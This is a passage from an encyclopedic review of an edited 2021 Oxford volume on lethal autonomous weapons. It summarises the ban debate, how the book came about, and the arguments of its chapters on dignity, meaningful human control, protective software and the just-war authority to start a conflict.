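# Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Re-Examining the Law and Ethics of Robotic Warfare

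## The book, its editors and the debate it entered

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Re-Examining the Law and Ethics of Robotic Warfare* is a collection of seventeen essays about weapons that pick and attack their own targets. Oxford University Press published it in February 2021. Its editors are Jai Galliott, who directs a research group on values and military technology at the Australian Defence Force Academy; Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada; and Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell.

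By then governments, campaigners and scholars had argued for most of a decade about whether to ban such weapons. The editors call that debate "lopsided" in the title of their introduction. They write in their description of the book that the public had seen a "heavily one-sided view of Killer Robots", in a discussion framed by the Terminator and HAL 9000, and that they hoped to "return some balance to the debate". They did not give each side equal room. They called the first part of the book "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons" and gave no part the opposite title, though several authors in the later parts have serious doubts.

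### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense adopted a nearly identical definition in 2012, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, notes that groups such as Human Rights Watch have generally used similar ones. People who accept this definition still disagree about which weapons it covers.

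One example is the close-in defence gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which warships have carried for decades to shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft. Normally a human operator identifies each threat and fires. When more arrive than a person can handle, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which the computer chooses the targets and shoots at them. The operator can still stop it with an override switch. More than two dozen militaries besides the American one have guns of this type, and Horowitz says they have used them without opposition.

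Israel's Harpy is harder to classify. It is a cruise missile that loiters over an area until it detects a certain type of radar, which it then destroys. No one selects the particular radar beforehand, so Horowitz counts the Harpy as arguably a fully autonomous weapon. But a person decides to launch it knowing what kind of target it will hit, and it runs no complicated algorithm that would make it unpredictable. Horowitz is troubled that it will attack a radar whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school.

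What a ban would prohibit depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. Horowitz points out that if homing munitions count, armies have had autonomous weapons since the Second World War. In *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, Natalia Jevglevskaja and Rain Liivoja, two of the book's contributors, describe how far apart states are on the definition. In 2018 China had in mind a system that can "learn autonomously" and expand its abilities beyond what people expect of it. A government that holds this view could sign a ban and keep all its existing weapons. Other states treat autonomy as a matter of degree, in which case close-in guns, fire-and-forget missiles and loitering munitions all qualify.

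A second set of terms describes the human's role. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can veto an attack that will otherwise go ahead, like the sailor beside a Phalanx close-in gun in automatic mode. But a veto does little if nobody has time to use it, so the line between on the loop and out of the loop is not firm. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on these weapons, classes the Phalanx as out of the loop, on the ground that a person's ability to monitor it and react is so much poorer than the machine's.

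This led to the demand for meaningful human control, which means that people must keep real control over decisions to use force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British group Article 36 with making the idea central to the debate through a series of papers in which it called for a legal requirement of human control over individual attacks. People with very different opinions adopted the phrase. It is the title of the book's fourth part, and the third chapter criticises it.

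The remaining terms come from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war regardless of the reasons for the war. Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may aim attacks at combatants and military objects but not at civilians. Proportionality in attack forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. These are separate tests. If a Harpy's target is a radar on a school roof, the radar may be a military object, and destroying it may still be disproportionate. The Martens clause is a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies. Opponents of autonomous weapons invoke it because no treaty deals specifically with such weapons.

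### The argument over a ban

The public debate began in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone had fielded them. In the same week, the Pentagon issued the directive that contains its definition of autonomous weapons. The next year, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In March 2014, a participant in a London conference wrote in *Autonomous Weapons at Chatham House* (2014), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, that within a year a ban had gone from "a fringe notion" to an item on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is the UN treaty under which states discuss the subject in Geneva.

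Experts first met there in May 2014. In 2015 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and many scientists signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban. From 2017 the talks took place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which adopts its reports by consensus. When the book was published, the group had produced neither a treaty nor a common definition. Many countries supported a pre-emptive ban, but *Warfare* lists Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that did not.

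Supporters of a ban relied mainly on three arguments. One was that machines cannot obey the law of war. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or noticing that an enemy soldier is about to surrender, requires understanding context. Horowitz gives the example of a human who holds fire on seeing a combatant put down a weapon, where a robot would carry out its order. At the Chatham House meeting, ban advocates and sceptics broadly agreed that, with the technology of the time, nobody could lawfully deploy autonomous weapons except in unusual places with no civilians, but they disagreed about whether that would change.

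Another argument concerns responsibility. Suppose a robot soldier clears a building of insurgents and kills the noncombatants inside. The programmer may never have imagined the situation, the commander may have been unable to predict what the robot would do, and the robot has no guilty mind to punish. Perhaps nobody can then be held responsible for the deaths, and the law can no longer deter similar ones.

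The argument from dignity holds that letting a machine decide to kill a person wrongs that person, even when the target is lawful and a commander is willing to take the blame. Better software might answer the worry about law, and new liability rules might answer the worry about blame, but neither would answer the argument from dignity, so the book's defenders of autonomous weapons have to answer it with philosophical arguments.

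The academic literature was probably lopsided against autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller (2015), who defend the use of these weapons, wrote in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that most authors opposed it. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja make a narrower complaint about the Group of Governmental Experts. They say its reports spell out the risks, including harm to civilians, a lower threshold for using force, and hacking, but barely mention possible benefits, such as better accuracy or munitions that destroy themselves before they can hurt anyone else. The 2019 report goes no further than suggesting that states consider how the technology might help in "upholding compliance" with the law.

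But *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had already argued against a ban in 2013, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin had for years maintained that machines without fear or anger might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. Although ban advocates may have been winning the argument in print, several of the states best able to build autonomous weapons did not want a ban, and their reluctance was enough to prevent one in the Geneva talks, which work by consensus. The editors acknowledge that the great powers had largely refused to support a ban.

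### From a conference to a book

The book goes back at least in part to a meeting at the University of Pennsylvania on 21 and 22 November 2014, hosted by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), an institute at the university's law school. According to CERL's *Annual Report 2014-2015* (2015), the centre publishes a volume of essays after each of its conferences and considers participants' papers for inclusion. MacIntosh and Ohlin sat on CERL's executive board, and each chaired a session at the meeting.

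Three papers on the reading list that CERL gave the participants correspond to chapters of the book. M. L. Cummings's paper on the human role in weapon design and Matthias Scheutz and Bertram Malle's on how people judge robots that kill have the same titles as their chapters. The third is a draft by MacIntosh, dated four days before the conference, whose long title begins *Firing, Forgetting* (2014). It covers much more than weapons, since MacIntosh also wanted to automate the making and enforcement of law. The draft seems to have become two pieces, an article on automating the rule of law, which a law journal printed in 2016, and a defence of fire-and-forget weapons, which is the book's opening chapter. Ohlin also gave a paper at the conference, on machine liability. The titles of the book's third and fourth parts are slightly altered versions of two session titles.

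Several people who contributed to the conference have no chapter in the book. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, gave an address on keeping weapons under human control. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch sat on a panel about a ban, and Peter Asaro contributed a paper on the Martens clause. The editors may not have excluded them. Sharkey's paper, for example, was already a draft for a different volume. But the book answers the leading campaigners without their participation, whereas the conference included them.

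The 2014 list of participants includes no Australian institution, but authors based in Australia wrote or co-wrote eight of the book's seventeen chapters. Most of them probably joined the project through Galliott. The book appeared in the Oxford Series in Ethics, National Security, and the Rule of Law, which, according to CERL's *Publications* page, grew out of the centre's work.

### The chapters and their authors

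Part I is "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons", Part II "Humans, Robots & Values", Part III "The Rationality of Automaticity" and Part IV "Developing Meaningful Human Control". The attitudes below are based on the authors' abstracts in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and elsewhere, the full text of chapter 10, and closely related articles for chapters 4 and 8. For chapters 3, 5, 12 and 13, they are based only on the titles, so they are more tentative.

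| Part | Chapter and authors | Subject | Attitude to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1. MacIntosh | Fire-and-forget weapons and human dignity | Defends them |
| I | 2. Baker | Comparison with mercenaries and military dogs | Finds common objections overstated |
| I | 3. McFarland, Galliott | Meaningful human control | Disputes it as an argument for a ban |
| I | 4. Scholz, Galliott | Software that blocks attacks on protected targets | Sees a duty to build it |
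| II | 5. Barela, Plaw | Claims of precision | Conditional on transparency |
| II | 6. Scheutz, Malle | How people judge machines' life-and-death decisions | Neutral |
| II | 7. Jevglevskaja, Liivoja | Humanitarian arguments in arms control | Wants benefits weighed with risks |
| II | 8. Galliott | Ethical principles for military AI | Accepts them, with principles |
| II | 9. Galliott, Baggiarini, Rupka | Survey of Australian officer cadets | Open, with cautions |
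| III | 10. Phillips | Who has the authority to start a war | Sees a conflict with just war theory |
| III | 11. Leveringhaus | Risk to civilians in future wars | Critical |
| III | 12. Ohlin | Resentment and similar responses to machines | Exploratory |
| III | 13. Evans | Neuroscience and moral machines | Exploratory |
| IV | 14. Krishnan | Lessons from biological weapons | Wants a ban on offensive systems |
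| IV | 15. Devitt | Theory of knowledge as a guide to design | Neutral by intention |
| IV | 16. Wyatt, Galliott | Regional rules to prevent escalation | Wants limits on the dangers |
| IV | 17. Cummings | Division of work between human and computer | Analytical |

The book's twenty-one authors include philosophers, international lawyers, a roboticist (Scheutz), a psychologist (Malle) and an engineer who once flew fighters for the US Navy (Cummings). Galliott is credited far more often than anyone else, having co-written the introduction and written or co-written five chapters, including half of Part I. MacIntosh and Ohlin have one chapter each.

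Many of the contributors also had ties to the armed forces. Galliott worked at the academy that trains Australia's officers and held a fellowship at West Point's Modern War Institute. The Australian academy's cadets are the subjects of chapter 9. Jason Scholz headed the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a government-funded Australian body that develops autonomous military systems, and Kate Devitt worked there as a scientist. The argument of chapter 4 first appeared in a US Air Force journal, in Galliott and Scholz (2018), *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*.

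CERL had its own links with the defence industry. The chair of its board, William Craven, had founded a company that sold software to US intelligence agencies, and Lockheed Martin gave the centre between $25,000 and $49,999 in the year of the conference. Lockheed partnered with CERL on a different conference, though, about ethics in the defence industry. CERL also had advisers and board members with opposite leanings. A board member of the arms control group Council for a Livable World sat on its executive board, and Mary Ellen O'Connell, a lawyer who holds that humans must make lethal decisions close to the moment of attack, sat on its advisory council.

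A reader can check an argument about dignity or blame without knowing who pays its author. The author's source of pay matters more when the chapter forecasts what military software will be able to do, because the reader has to take more of the forecast on trust. Scholz, for example, ran an organisation whose business was to build such software.

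## The case against a ban

The book's opening chapter, *Fire and Forget* (MacIntosh 2021), relies less on forecasts about software than on an argument about why anyone would want a human in control of a weapon. MacIntosh argues mainly against Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro. (The details here come from the public penultimate draft.) O'Connell wants a human decision just before the kill because that is the last chance to reconsider, like the final phone call to a governor who might stay an execution. Asaro holds that public morality already expects meaningful human control and that the law should adopt this expectation. MacIntosh thinks neither has argued for the position in any depth.

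### When a last look makes things worse

MacIntosh starts with a choice between a bad human, who would kill someone who does not deserve it, and a good robot, which would kill only someone who does. In his view, anyone would pick the robot, so what matters is "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about.

The next premise is that a decent commander chooses the option with the highest expected moral value. For each option, she multiplies the moral value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She counts breaches of distinction and proportionality as bad outcomes, and she uses the best information available at launch.

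Being ready to reconsider an attack can have both good and bad outcomes, and sometimes it is worse on balance than committing to the attack. MacIntosh concludes that in those cases the commander should launch the weapon and leave it alone. When reconsidering does make sense, making the right decision matters more than whether a human or a machine makes it.

MacIntosh lists thirteen kinds of case, of which five bear most directly on real weapons. In the first, the commander thinks more clearly when she makes her plan than she will in battle. MacIntosh argues that she should still call off the attack if she learns that far more people will die than she predicted, but that a pang of compassion she foresaw is no reason to stop. He considers an objection drawn from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, that a person who finds she cannot go through with a killing may have learned that mercy is right.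 He answers that someone who already knows the horror of killing has little to learn, and that others can learn afterwards from film of the event or from witnesses and relatives. This answer is weak, because learning afterwards comes too late for the person killed.

The second case is about hacking. A weapon that its owner can recall needs a radio link, which an enemy might hack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the link gives the commander a 5% chance of preventing a wrong worth 100 units of moral harm, and gives the enemy a 10% chance of causing a wrong of the same size. The link then prevents an expected 5 units of harm (0.05 × 100) and causes an expected 10 (0.10 × 100), so the commander does better to send the weapon without it. If engineers cut the risk of hacking to 2%, the expected harm from hacking falls to 2 units, and she does better to keep the link. But if a hacked weapon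 would do five times as much harm as the wrong she hopes to prevent, even a 2% risk means 10 units of expected harm, and she should again do without the link. MacIntosh's reasoning therefore doesn't settle whether weapons in general should be recallable. The answer depends on engineering estimates, and the people making them will often be the ones who want the weapon.

In the third case, a killing is necessary but would leave the soldier who did it traumatised, or coarsened and more likely to do evil later. Using a machine would avoid this harm because it has no conscience to injure. Commanders already spare their own consciences when they let subordinates choose exactly whom to kill. But the burden on the conscience presumably also makes people slower to kill. This case therefore seems to need an answer to the worry that autonomous weapons would make killing too easy, which MacIntosh leaves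 to an unpublished companion paper.

The last two cases concern precision and speed. An autonomous gun on an aircraft carrier can shoot down anything large, fast and close that does not identify itself as a civilian aircraft, because MacIntosh says anything over a carrier is an enemy. An airliner with a broken transponder would also fit that description. On land, a machine with a metal detector might detect who is armed and "therefore a genuine threat". MacIntosh also argues that a machine that must wait for a human to approve each shot will kill fewer legitimate targets and spare fewer other people.

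Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who supports a ban, gives the best reply to the argument from precision in *Robots and respect* (2016). He grants that machines may distinguish targets well where there are few civilians, as in submarine or air-to-air combat. Elsewhere, detecting a weapon would not be enough to identify a legitimate target. In many war zones men carry guns as a matter of honour, and a wounded soldier who can no longer fight may look just like one lying in ambush. Sparrow doubted that a computer could make such judgements without human-level intelligence. AI has since improved a great deal, so that forecast is now less secure.

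Sparrow also objects to judging autonomous weapons by comparison with human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused by the fact that other soldiers kill three. On this view, a commander owes it to each civilian not to send a machine she expects to break the rules, even if it would break them less often than her troops. Someone who accepts this will not be persuaded by MacIntosh's totals. But it is hard to see how to apply a standard of perfection to soldiers and weapons that everyone knows will sometimes fail.

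### The good commander

MacIntosh assumes throughout that the commander has morally acceptable goals. Campaigners for a ban also worry about commanders who are careless, cruel or under orders from a cruel government. The opening comparison is similarly limited because it pairs a bad human with a good robot. If the robot were the bad one, everybody would choose the human. The example shows that being human is not what makes a controller trustworthy, but it gives no reason to expect good robots.

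In an earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), MacIntosh accepts that fallible people will design the machines, but expects them to work in calm conditions, with colleagues checking the work, overseers looking for bias and interest groups giving their opinions. This is plausible for some governments. MacIntosh also says that the hardest skills to automate are perceptual ones, such as understanding a situation and recognizing the things in it. Telling combatants from civilians, as the principle of distinction requires, depends on those skills, so a machine programmed with excellent principles could still shoot the wrong person.

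MacIntosh's thirteen cases, if they work, show that using an autonomous weapon is sometimes right, but that isn't enough to reject a ban. A treaty has to cover good and bad commanders alike, and states may reasonably prohibit a weapon that would occasionally do good if permitting it would do more harm overall. MacIntosh thinks landmines are wrong because armies lay them with no plan for deactivating them, even though wars predictably end. He would accept mines that decayed into something harmless. That reasoning supports a middle course of rules on how long and where a weapon may operate, and many people who worry about autonomous weapons would welcome such rules.

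### Dignity

MacIntosh doubts that death by robot is wrong in itself, but argues that it could be justified even if it were. Pain is bad in itself, yet a person should still grab a hot door knob to escape a burning building. Likewise, if Islamic State fighters are about to overrun a village whose only defense is an automatic sentry gun, the villagers should switch it on.

MacIntosh then argues that being killed by a machine may even be more dignified than being killed by a person. Someone facing a slow beheading would prefer a quick death by machine. A human killer could take pity and does not, which adds to the victim's anguish, whereas death by machine is more like death in a natural disaster. And nobody dying of thirst in a desert would refuse water because a drone had selected them to receive it, so, the argument goes, harm should be no different. These examples are weaker than the sentry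 gun example. The captive chooses to be killed by the machine, but an enemy soldier does not. Giving water to a thirsty person needs no justification, while killing someone does, and the objection to the robot is that nobody has considered whether killing this particular person is justified.

Sparrow tries to explain what is wrong with letting a machine choose whom to kill. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that soldiers must treat even their enemies as persons, which includes recognising what it is about them that makes it permissible to attack them. When a machine picks the target, no one seems to stand in that relation to the person who dies. But Sparrow sees a problem with this argument, because if the robot is only a tool, the relation holds between the victim and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does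 not know who will die either, and the ethics of war has not ruled out cruise missiles.

Sparrow falls back on an argument from convention. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, even though the dead person does not suffer, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings. Sparrow believes most people today feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. If so, the feeling is reason enough for a treaty. Sparrow admits that this case is much weaker than critics of the weapons might prefer, and it would presumably fail if the feeling faded.

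MacIntosh partly concedes the point, accepting that there may be a duty to respect even a wrong-headed enemy's idea of dignity, and perhaps to take some personal risk to do so. The sentry gun example does not refute Sparrow, because most people would mutilate a corpse if that were the only way to save a village but would still want mutilation to be a war crime.

Leonard Kahn, a philosopher at Loyola University New Orleans, goes further than MacIntosh in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), arguing that dignity can require the use of these weapons. (Galliott was one of the article's two reviewers.) Kahn imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only available soldiers would probably attack civilians, while a very advanced autonomous weapon would reliably spare them. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if capturing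 the position would also prevent mass abuses of civilians. In a third version, the officer has well-behaved soldiers but the weapon is even more accurate, and Kahn thinks the officer must still use it.

Kahn accepts for the sake of argument that the weapon expresses contempt for the enemy soldiers, but replies that this violates only their non-basic dignity, and that basic dignity takes priority. Torture and enslavement, for example, violate basic dignity because they damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life. In Kahn's view, failing to protect civilians as well as possible also violates basic dignity. Kahn admits to asserting the priority of basic dignity "rather dogmatically", and an opponent need not accept it. The philosopher Fiorella Battaglia, for one, defends the Kantian view that giving machines authority over life and death is wrong however advanced they become.

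Kahn's cases also leave out the option of keeping the decision to attack with soldiers. If a machine can tell civilians from fighters so well, the officer could let it advise soldiers or block their mistakes. Kahn also wrote in July 2022 that there were few if any settings in which autonomous weapons would consistently do better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers. The article is therefore more a case for developing and regulating the weapons than for using the ones that existed then.

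### Mercenaries and dogs

In *The Robot Dogs of War*, Deane-Peter Baker (2021), a military ethicist at UNSW Canberra, wants to replace the Terminator with better comparisons for autonomous weapons. The details here come from his later book, *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, which discusses the comparisons at greater length. Baker points out that armies have always used fighters they do not fully control, including animals. In the Second World War, the Americans planned to drop bats carrying small firebombs over Japanese cities, and an accidental release started a fire that destroyed a hangar and a general's car. Today special forces send dogs with cameras into buildings to attack anyone who is armed. According to one unconfirmed newspaper report, a British dog killed a gunman in Syria in 2018. Baker knows of no published objection to war dogs apart from concern for the dogs.

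Baker takes three complaints about mercenaries from Machiavelli: they are not bloodthirsty enough, they may seize power, and they fight for the wrong reasons. Baker replies that the first is not a moral failing and that national armies are at least as tempted to seize power. The complaint about motives takes longer to answer, and it parallels the objection that a robot kills for no reason of its own. Baker considers objections based on trust, control, accountability, motives and dignity in turn, and concludes that even together they do not justify a ban on autonomous weapons.

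The comparisons with mercenaries and war dogs work well against anyone who thinks it is always wrong to use a fighter whose actions nobody can fully predict. They work less well on accountability. A court can try a mercenary, and a dog's handler is usually close by. Baker notes the wide agreement that autonomous weapons cannot answer for what they do, and their commander may be far away. The comparison with dogs is also weaker on scale, because an army cannot quickly make thousands of copies of a trained dog. People may be silent about war dogs only because there are few of them and they rarely kill anyone.

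In UNSW's *Should we ban killer robots* (2022), Baker expects autonomous weapons to play little more than a supporting role for some time, since the sophisticated ones will be expensive and the cheap ones limited. He also mentions the argument that a ban would bind only those who obey it and give everyone else an advantage. The same is true of any arms treaty, so the argument is persuasive only if there is some reason cheating would be easier or more advantageous here. It might be easier because a supervised drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which inspectors would find hard to check.

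### Human control as an argument for a ban

In the third chapter, Tim McFarland and Jai Galliott dispute the use of meaningful human control as an argument against killer robots. The closest published guide to their reasoning is McFarland's chapter *Understanding Weapon Autonomy* (2020), from another book, which treats autonomy as a form of control over a machine that comes in degrees. On this view, the people who write a weapon's software and set its limits are controlling it, only earlier and less directly than someone pulling a trigger. If that is right, it is a mistake to argue that a weapon should be banned because its autonomy puts it outside human control.

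The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* takes a similar view. It considers a strike that kills six noncombatants and argues that it is wrong to ask only whether the operator had control, because the designers had some control, as did the planner who authorised the weapon for that area.

However, control in advance covers only the situations people foresaw. A designer can program a weapon to avoid schools but cannot know that a class will be walking past the target on Tuesday. The argument also weakens the case for a ban more than the case for regulation. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) record that many supporters of a ban proposed requiring meaningful human control, but Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that states have shown more interest in this requirement than in a pre-emptive ban. A government that accepts McFarland's account of autonomy could still demand control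 at every stage, with tests before use, limits on area and time, and a person responsible for the launch.

### Software that can only stop an attack

Jason Scholz and Galliott ask in the fourth chapter why weapons do not already have software that stops them from hitting a hospital. They call their proposal minimally-just AI and explain it most fully in their 2018 article. Humans choose the target through the usual military process. As the weapon approaches, its software searches the target area for anything on a short list of protected things, such as a red cross, a protected site or a signal of surrender. If it finds one that the planners did not expect, it aborts the attack and keeps a log for later review.

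Galliott and Scholz contrast this with "maximally-just" AI, their term for a machine that makes every moral choice. Their example is Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a prototype that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, including proportionality. Such a machine has to weigh interests against each other to work out what is permissible, and it may make a fatal mistake. The minimal system only has to recognise a few things that are nearly always impermissible to attack. Galliott and Scholz think militaries have a duty to build the minimal kind, while the maximal kind is optional and might be unethical.

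Enemies might try to fool the software by painting red crosses on their ammunition stores. This is a war crime, and Galliott and Scholz think the Red Cross could help expose it by checking suspicious sites. Enemies could also use patterns that confuse image recognition. In one experiment, researchers added markings that looked like ordinary wear to a stop sign, and a neural network misidentified it as a speed-limit sign every time. Another team found that a system that located the sign before classifying it was never fooled. Galliott and Scholz want the code and training images to be public, so that people can find such weaknesses and poorer countries can use the software cheaply.

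Software that cancels attacks on people or objects marked with a red cross looks like a sensible way to save lives, though most civilians wear no such marking and it would do little for a family near a lawful target. It mostly fails as an argument against a ban on autonomous weapons, because a human picks the target and the machine can only cancel the attack, so a weapon with this software need not be autonomous. Galliott and Scholz read the campaigners as wanting to ban all AI in weapons. But the objection in the letter they quote is to machines determining "who lives and dies", and a treaty against that could easily allow software that only prevents attacks.

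### Risks and benefits in Geneva

In the seventh chapter, Natalia Jevglevskaja and Rain Liivoja do not oppose arms control. In a summary of the chapter, they write that the Geneva group says little about the weapons' benefits for political reasons, as many participants think discussing benefits would make the weapons look legitimate and hinder a ban.

They point out that both sides in earlier debates also appealed to humanity. Some people defended chemical weapons because gas killed or permanently injured a fairly low share of its victims. In 2006 the United States said that a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, would lead to "more suffering and less discrimination". In the talk *The Better Instincts of Humanity*, Liivoja describes the general argument that a weapon does less harm than whatever soldiers would use instead.

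Campaigners prefer the example of blinding lasers, which states prohibited before armies had used them widely. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja reply that states could reliably predict the harm from lasers because they had early evidence of what lasers do on a battlefield. The harm from autonomous weapons is harder to predict because states cannot agree on what these weapons are.

The point about lasers is fair, but the other two parallels do not help the sceptics much. Many states banned both chemical weapons and cluster munitions after hearing that the alternatives were worse. The benefits are also uncertain, as Jevglevskaja and Liivoja acknowledge, although they think some can be projected from existing systems with limited autonomy. But the self-destructing munitions they mention do not need to be able to choose whom to attack, so states could keep them and still ban weapons that can.

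## Doubts and proposals for control within the volume

Most contributors who doubt the case for autonomous weapons write in the book's third part. Some of the problems they raise would remain even if the weapons obeyed the law of war perfectly, such as who decided to start the fighting and how the people living through it would react.

### Who decides to go to war

Jus ad bellum is the set of principles for judging whether going to war is just, as opposed to how soldiers should behave once it has begun. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, lists just cause, right intent, proper authority, last resort, probability of success and proportionality. Proportionality here means that the harm the war as a whole will do must not be out of proportion to the good it will do.

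Phillips begins with Heather Roff's 2015 argument that planning to use autonomous weapons makes even a defensive war disproportionate. In Roff's example, State A attacks State D without justification. D may fight back, but it must count every harm it foresees and only the benefits connected with its defence. Roff takes this asymmetry from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who says that damage to the world's economy counts against a war but a boost to the economy does not count in its favour.

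Roff first suggests that if machines make up D's front line, A's attack destroys only property, and nobody may kill to protect property. Phillips replies that D is still defending its territory. Roff expected that reply, and her main argument concerns the longer term. D's calculation may be correct for one round of fighting, but autonomous weapons would embitter the other side and make a settlement harder. She thinks American drones have already done this by helping terrorist groups recruit. Other countries would then acquire autonomous weapons too, and war would become easier to start. Roff thinks these later harms outweigh the good of D's defending itself.

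Phillips appeals to the principle of last resort to answer the fear that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent. A state that respects this principle will try diplomacy first, however easy war becomes. He expects few abuses because he thinks the states able to build autonomous weapons are large, stable democracies with plenty of oversight. This was doubtful even when the book came out. Russia was one of the countries resisting a ban, and Devitt (2021) notes in another chapter, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that militant groups already use weapons of increasing autonomy.

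On bitterness, Phillips says that justice does not require anyone to appease an aggressor, and that the weaker side always resents the stronger side's advantages. In wars between states and armed groups, the imbalance is already so large that autonomous weapons might add little hatred. But Roff's worry applies even if the aggressor deserves no sympathy, because if the survivors are angry enough to keep fighting, the defending state is less likely to get the peace it went to war for. Phillips himself accepts that a state has reason to avoid a way of fighting that makes its just cause harder to achieve.

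Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, reject Roff's argument on other grounds. Showing that autonomous weapons would do more harm over a series of wars would require working out how the length and severity of each war affect the next, and there is no rule for doing that. They also discuss the claim that leaders will go to war sooner if fewer of their own soldiers will die. They say a leader who does so violates the principle of last resort, but they blame the leader rather than the weapon. They conclude that jus ad bellum is not the best test of autonomous weapons, but deny that this makes the weapons acceptable.

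Their doubts about prediction also count against Phillips, who is fairly confident that wars would not become more frequent. And treaty negotiators can reasonably care about what tempts leaders into war, even if the leaders would be to blame.

Phillips himself sees a problem with proper authority. On the usual view, only a legitimate state may start a war. Roff was writing about weapons that a state uses after hostilities have begun, but Phillips imagines an unsupervised system that a state has set up in peacetime to watch for threats from armed groups abroad. The system pieces together evidence of an imminent attack from more data than any human could read. The threat is real, and diplomacy cannot stop it. The machines kill or capture the right people and keep civilian casualties to a minimum. They may notify the army, but the army has no time to respond. Phillips asks, "Who went to war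 here?"

One contributor doubts that a state has decided to fight a war if its government never considered it. If no state decided to fight, it is unclear whether the violence counts as an armed conflict, and people caught up in it might lose the protection of international humanitarian law.

One reply is that the government authorised the fighting when it switched the system on. International law already treats the acts of a state's organs as acts of the state. Phillips thinks defenders like MacIntosh cannot give this reply, because they want machines to enforce the law impartially instead of carrying out a nation's political will. Phillips may be right about MacIntosh, but a less ambitious defender could say that the government decided to go to war when it chose the threshold at which the system attacks.

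His argument about vetoes, which draws on the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, is harder to answer. If citizens object to a war fought in their name, or the people it is supposed to help object, that is evidence that the war is unjust. If Kuwaitis had opposed the Gulf War, for example, the United States would have had good reason to think it had miscalculated. But if a machine starts and finishes a war before anyone hears of it, neither group has a chance to veto it.

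Phillips also acknowledges objections to the requirement of proper authority. The philosopher Cécile Fabre would drop it altogether, and governments with proper authority do start unjust wars. He finds it hard to imagine a competent machine starting the Iraq War. He concludes that autonomous weapons of this kind cannot satisfy the existing principles, but that "regulation need not necessitate prohibition". He leaves open whether the principles should change.

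Blanchard and Taddeo, who do not discuss Phillips's chapter, write that the requirement of a lawful authority is unrelated to the weapons a state uses in the war. That is true if people declare the war and then choose the weapons, but in Phillips's example the weapon starts the war. His objection is narrow, though, because it does not apply to a Harpy that an officer launches in a war already under way. A government could also answer the objection by never letting a machine start hostilities.

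### Resentment

In *Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes*, Ohlin (2021), one of the book's editors, gives a reason to take Roff's worry about bitterness seriously. He draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who used "reactive attitudes" for responses, such as resentment and gratitude, that treat their object as a responsible agent. A man hit by a falling branch feels pain, but if his neighbour hits him, he also resents the neighbour.

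Ohlin regards an autonomous weapon as a deterministic machine, which would put it in the same category as the branch. But he argues that as these weapons behave in more complex ways, even soldiers and policymakers will find it hard to keep seeing them that way. Civilians and enemy fighters may respond to them as free agents and resent what they do.

This matters most in a counterinsurgency, where an army fights rebels who live among people whose support it needs. Advocates of autonomous weapons often argue that the weapons would kill fewer bystanders in such wars. Ohlin thinks it is far from certain that this would make the population less hostile, however detached and careful the machine's decisions are. Some resentment of killing is inevitable, and he calls the weapons an "unreliable tool" for reducing it.

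Ohlin thus weakens one of the more practical arguments for these weapons, although he is an editor of a book meant to correct a bias against them. His view also fits badly with MacIntosh's suggestion that death by machine is like death in a natural disaster, because people who can't help seeing the machine as an agent won't experience it that way. The moral argument for killing fewer people survives, since an army that kills ten civilians instead of thirty has done better even if the village hates it just as much. The number of dead probably makes some difference to how people feel, and Ohlin claims only that a commander cannot count on that difference.

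### Accidents and bad information

Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, worries about recklessness. The details here come from his later handbook chapter, *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022), which cites his chapter in the book on this point. He suggests that precise weapons already encourage armies to take unreasonable risks, such as attacking targets in crowded cities, because commanders trust the technology. Autonomous weapons are also not fully predictable. A submarine might mistake a boat carrying refugees for an enemy vessel, or a robot might learn to treat children as threats after one child throws a rock. He concludes that using these weapons is reckless for now, except in a few settings, such as extremely remote places.

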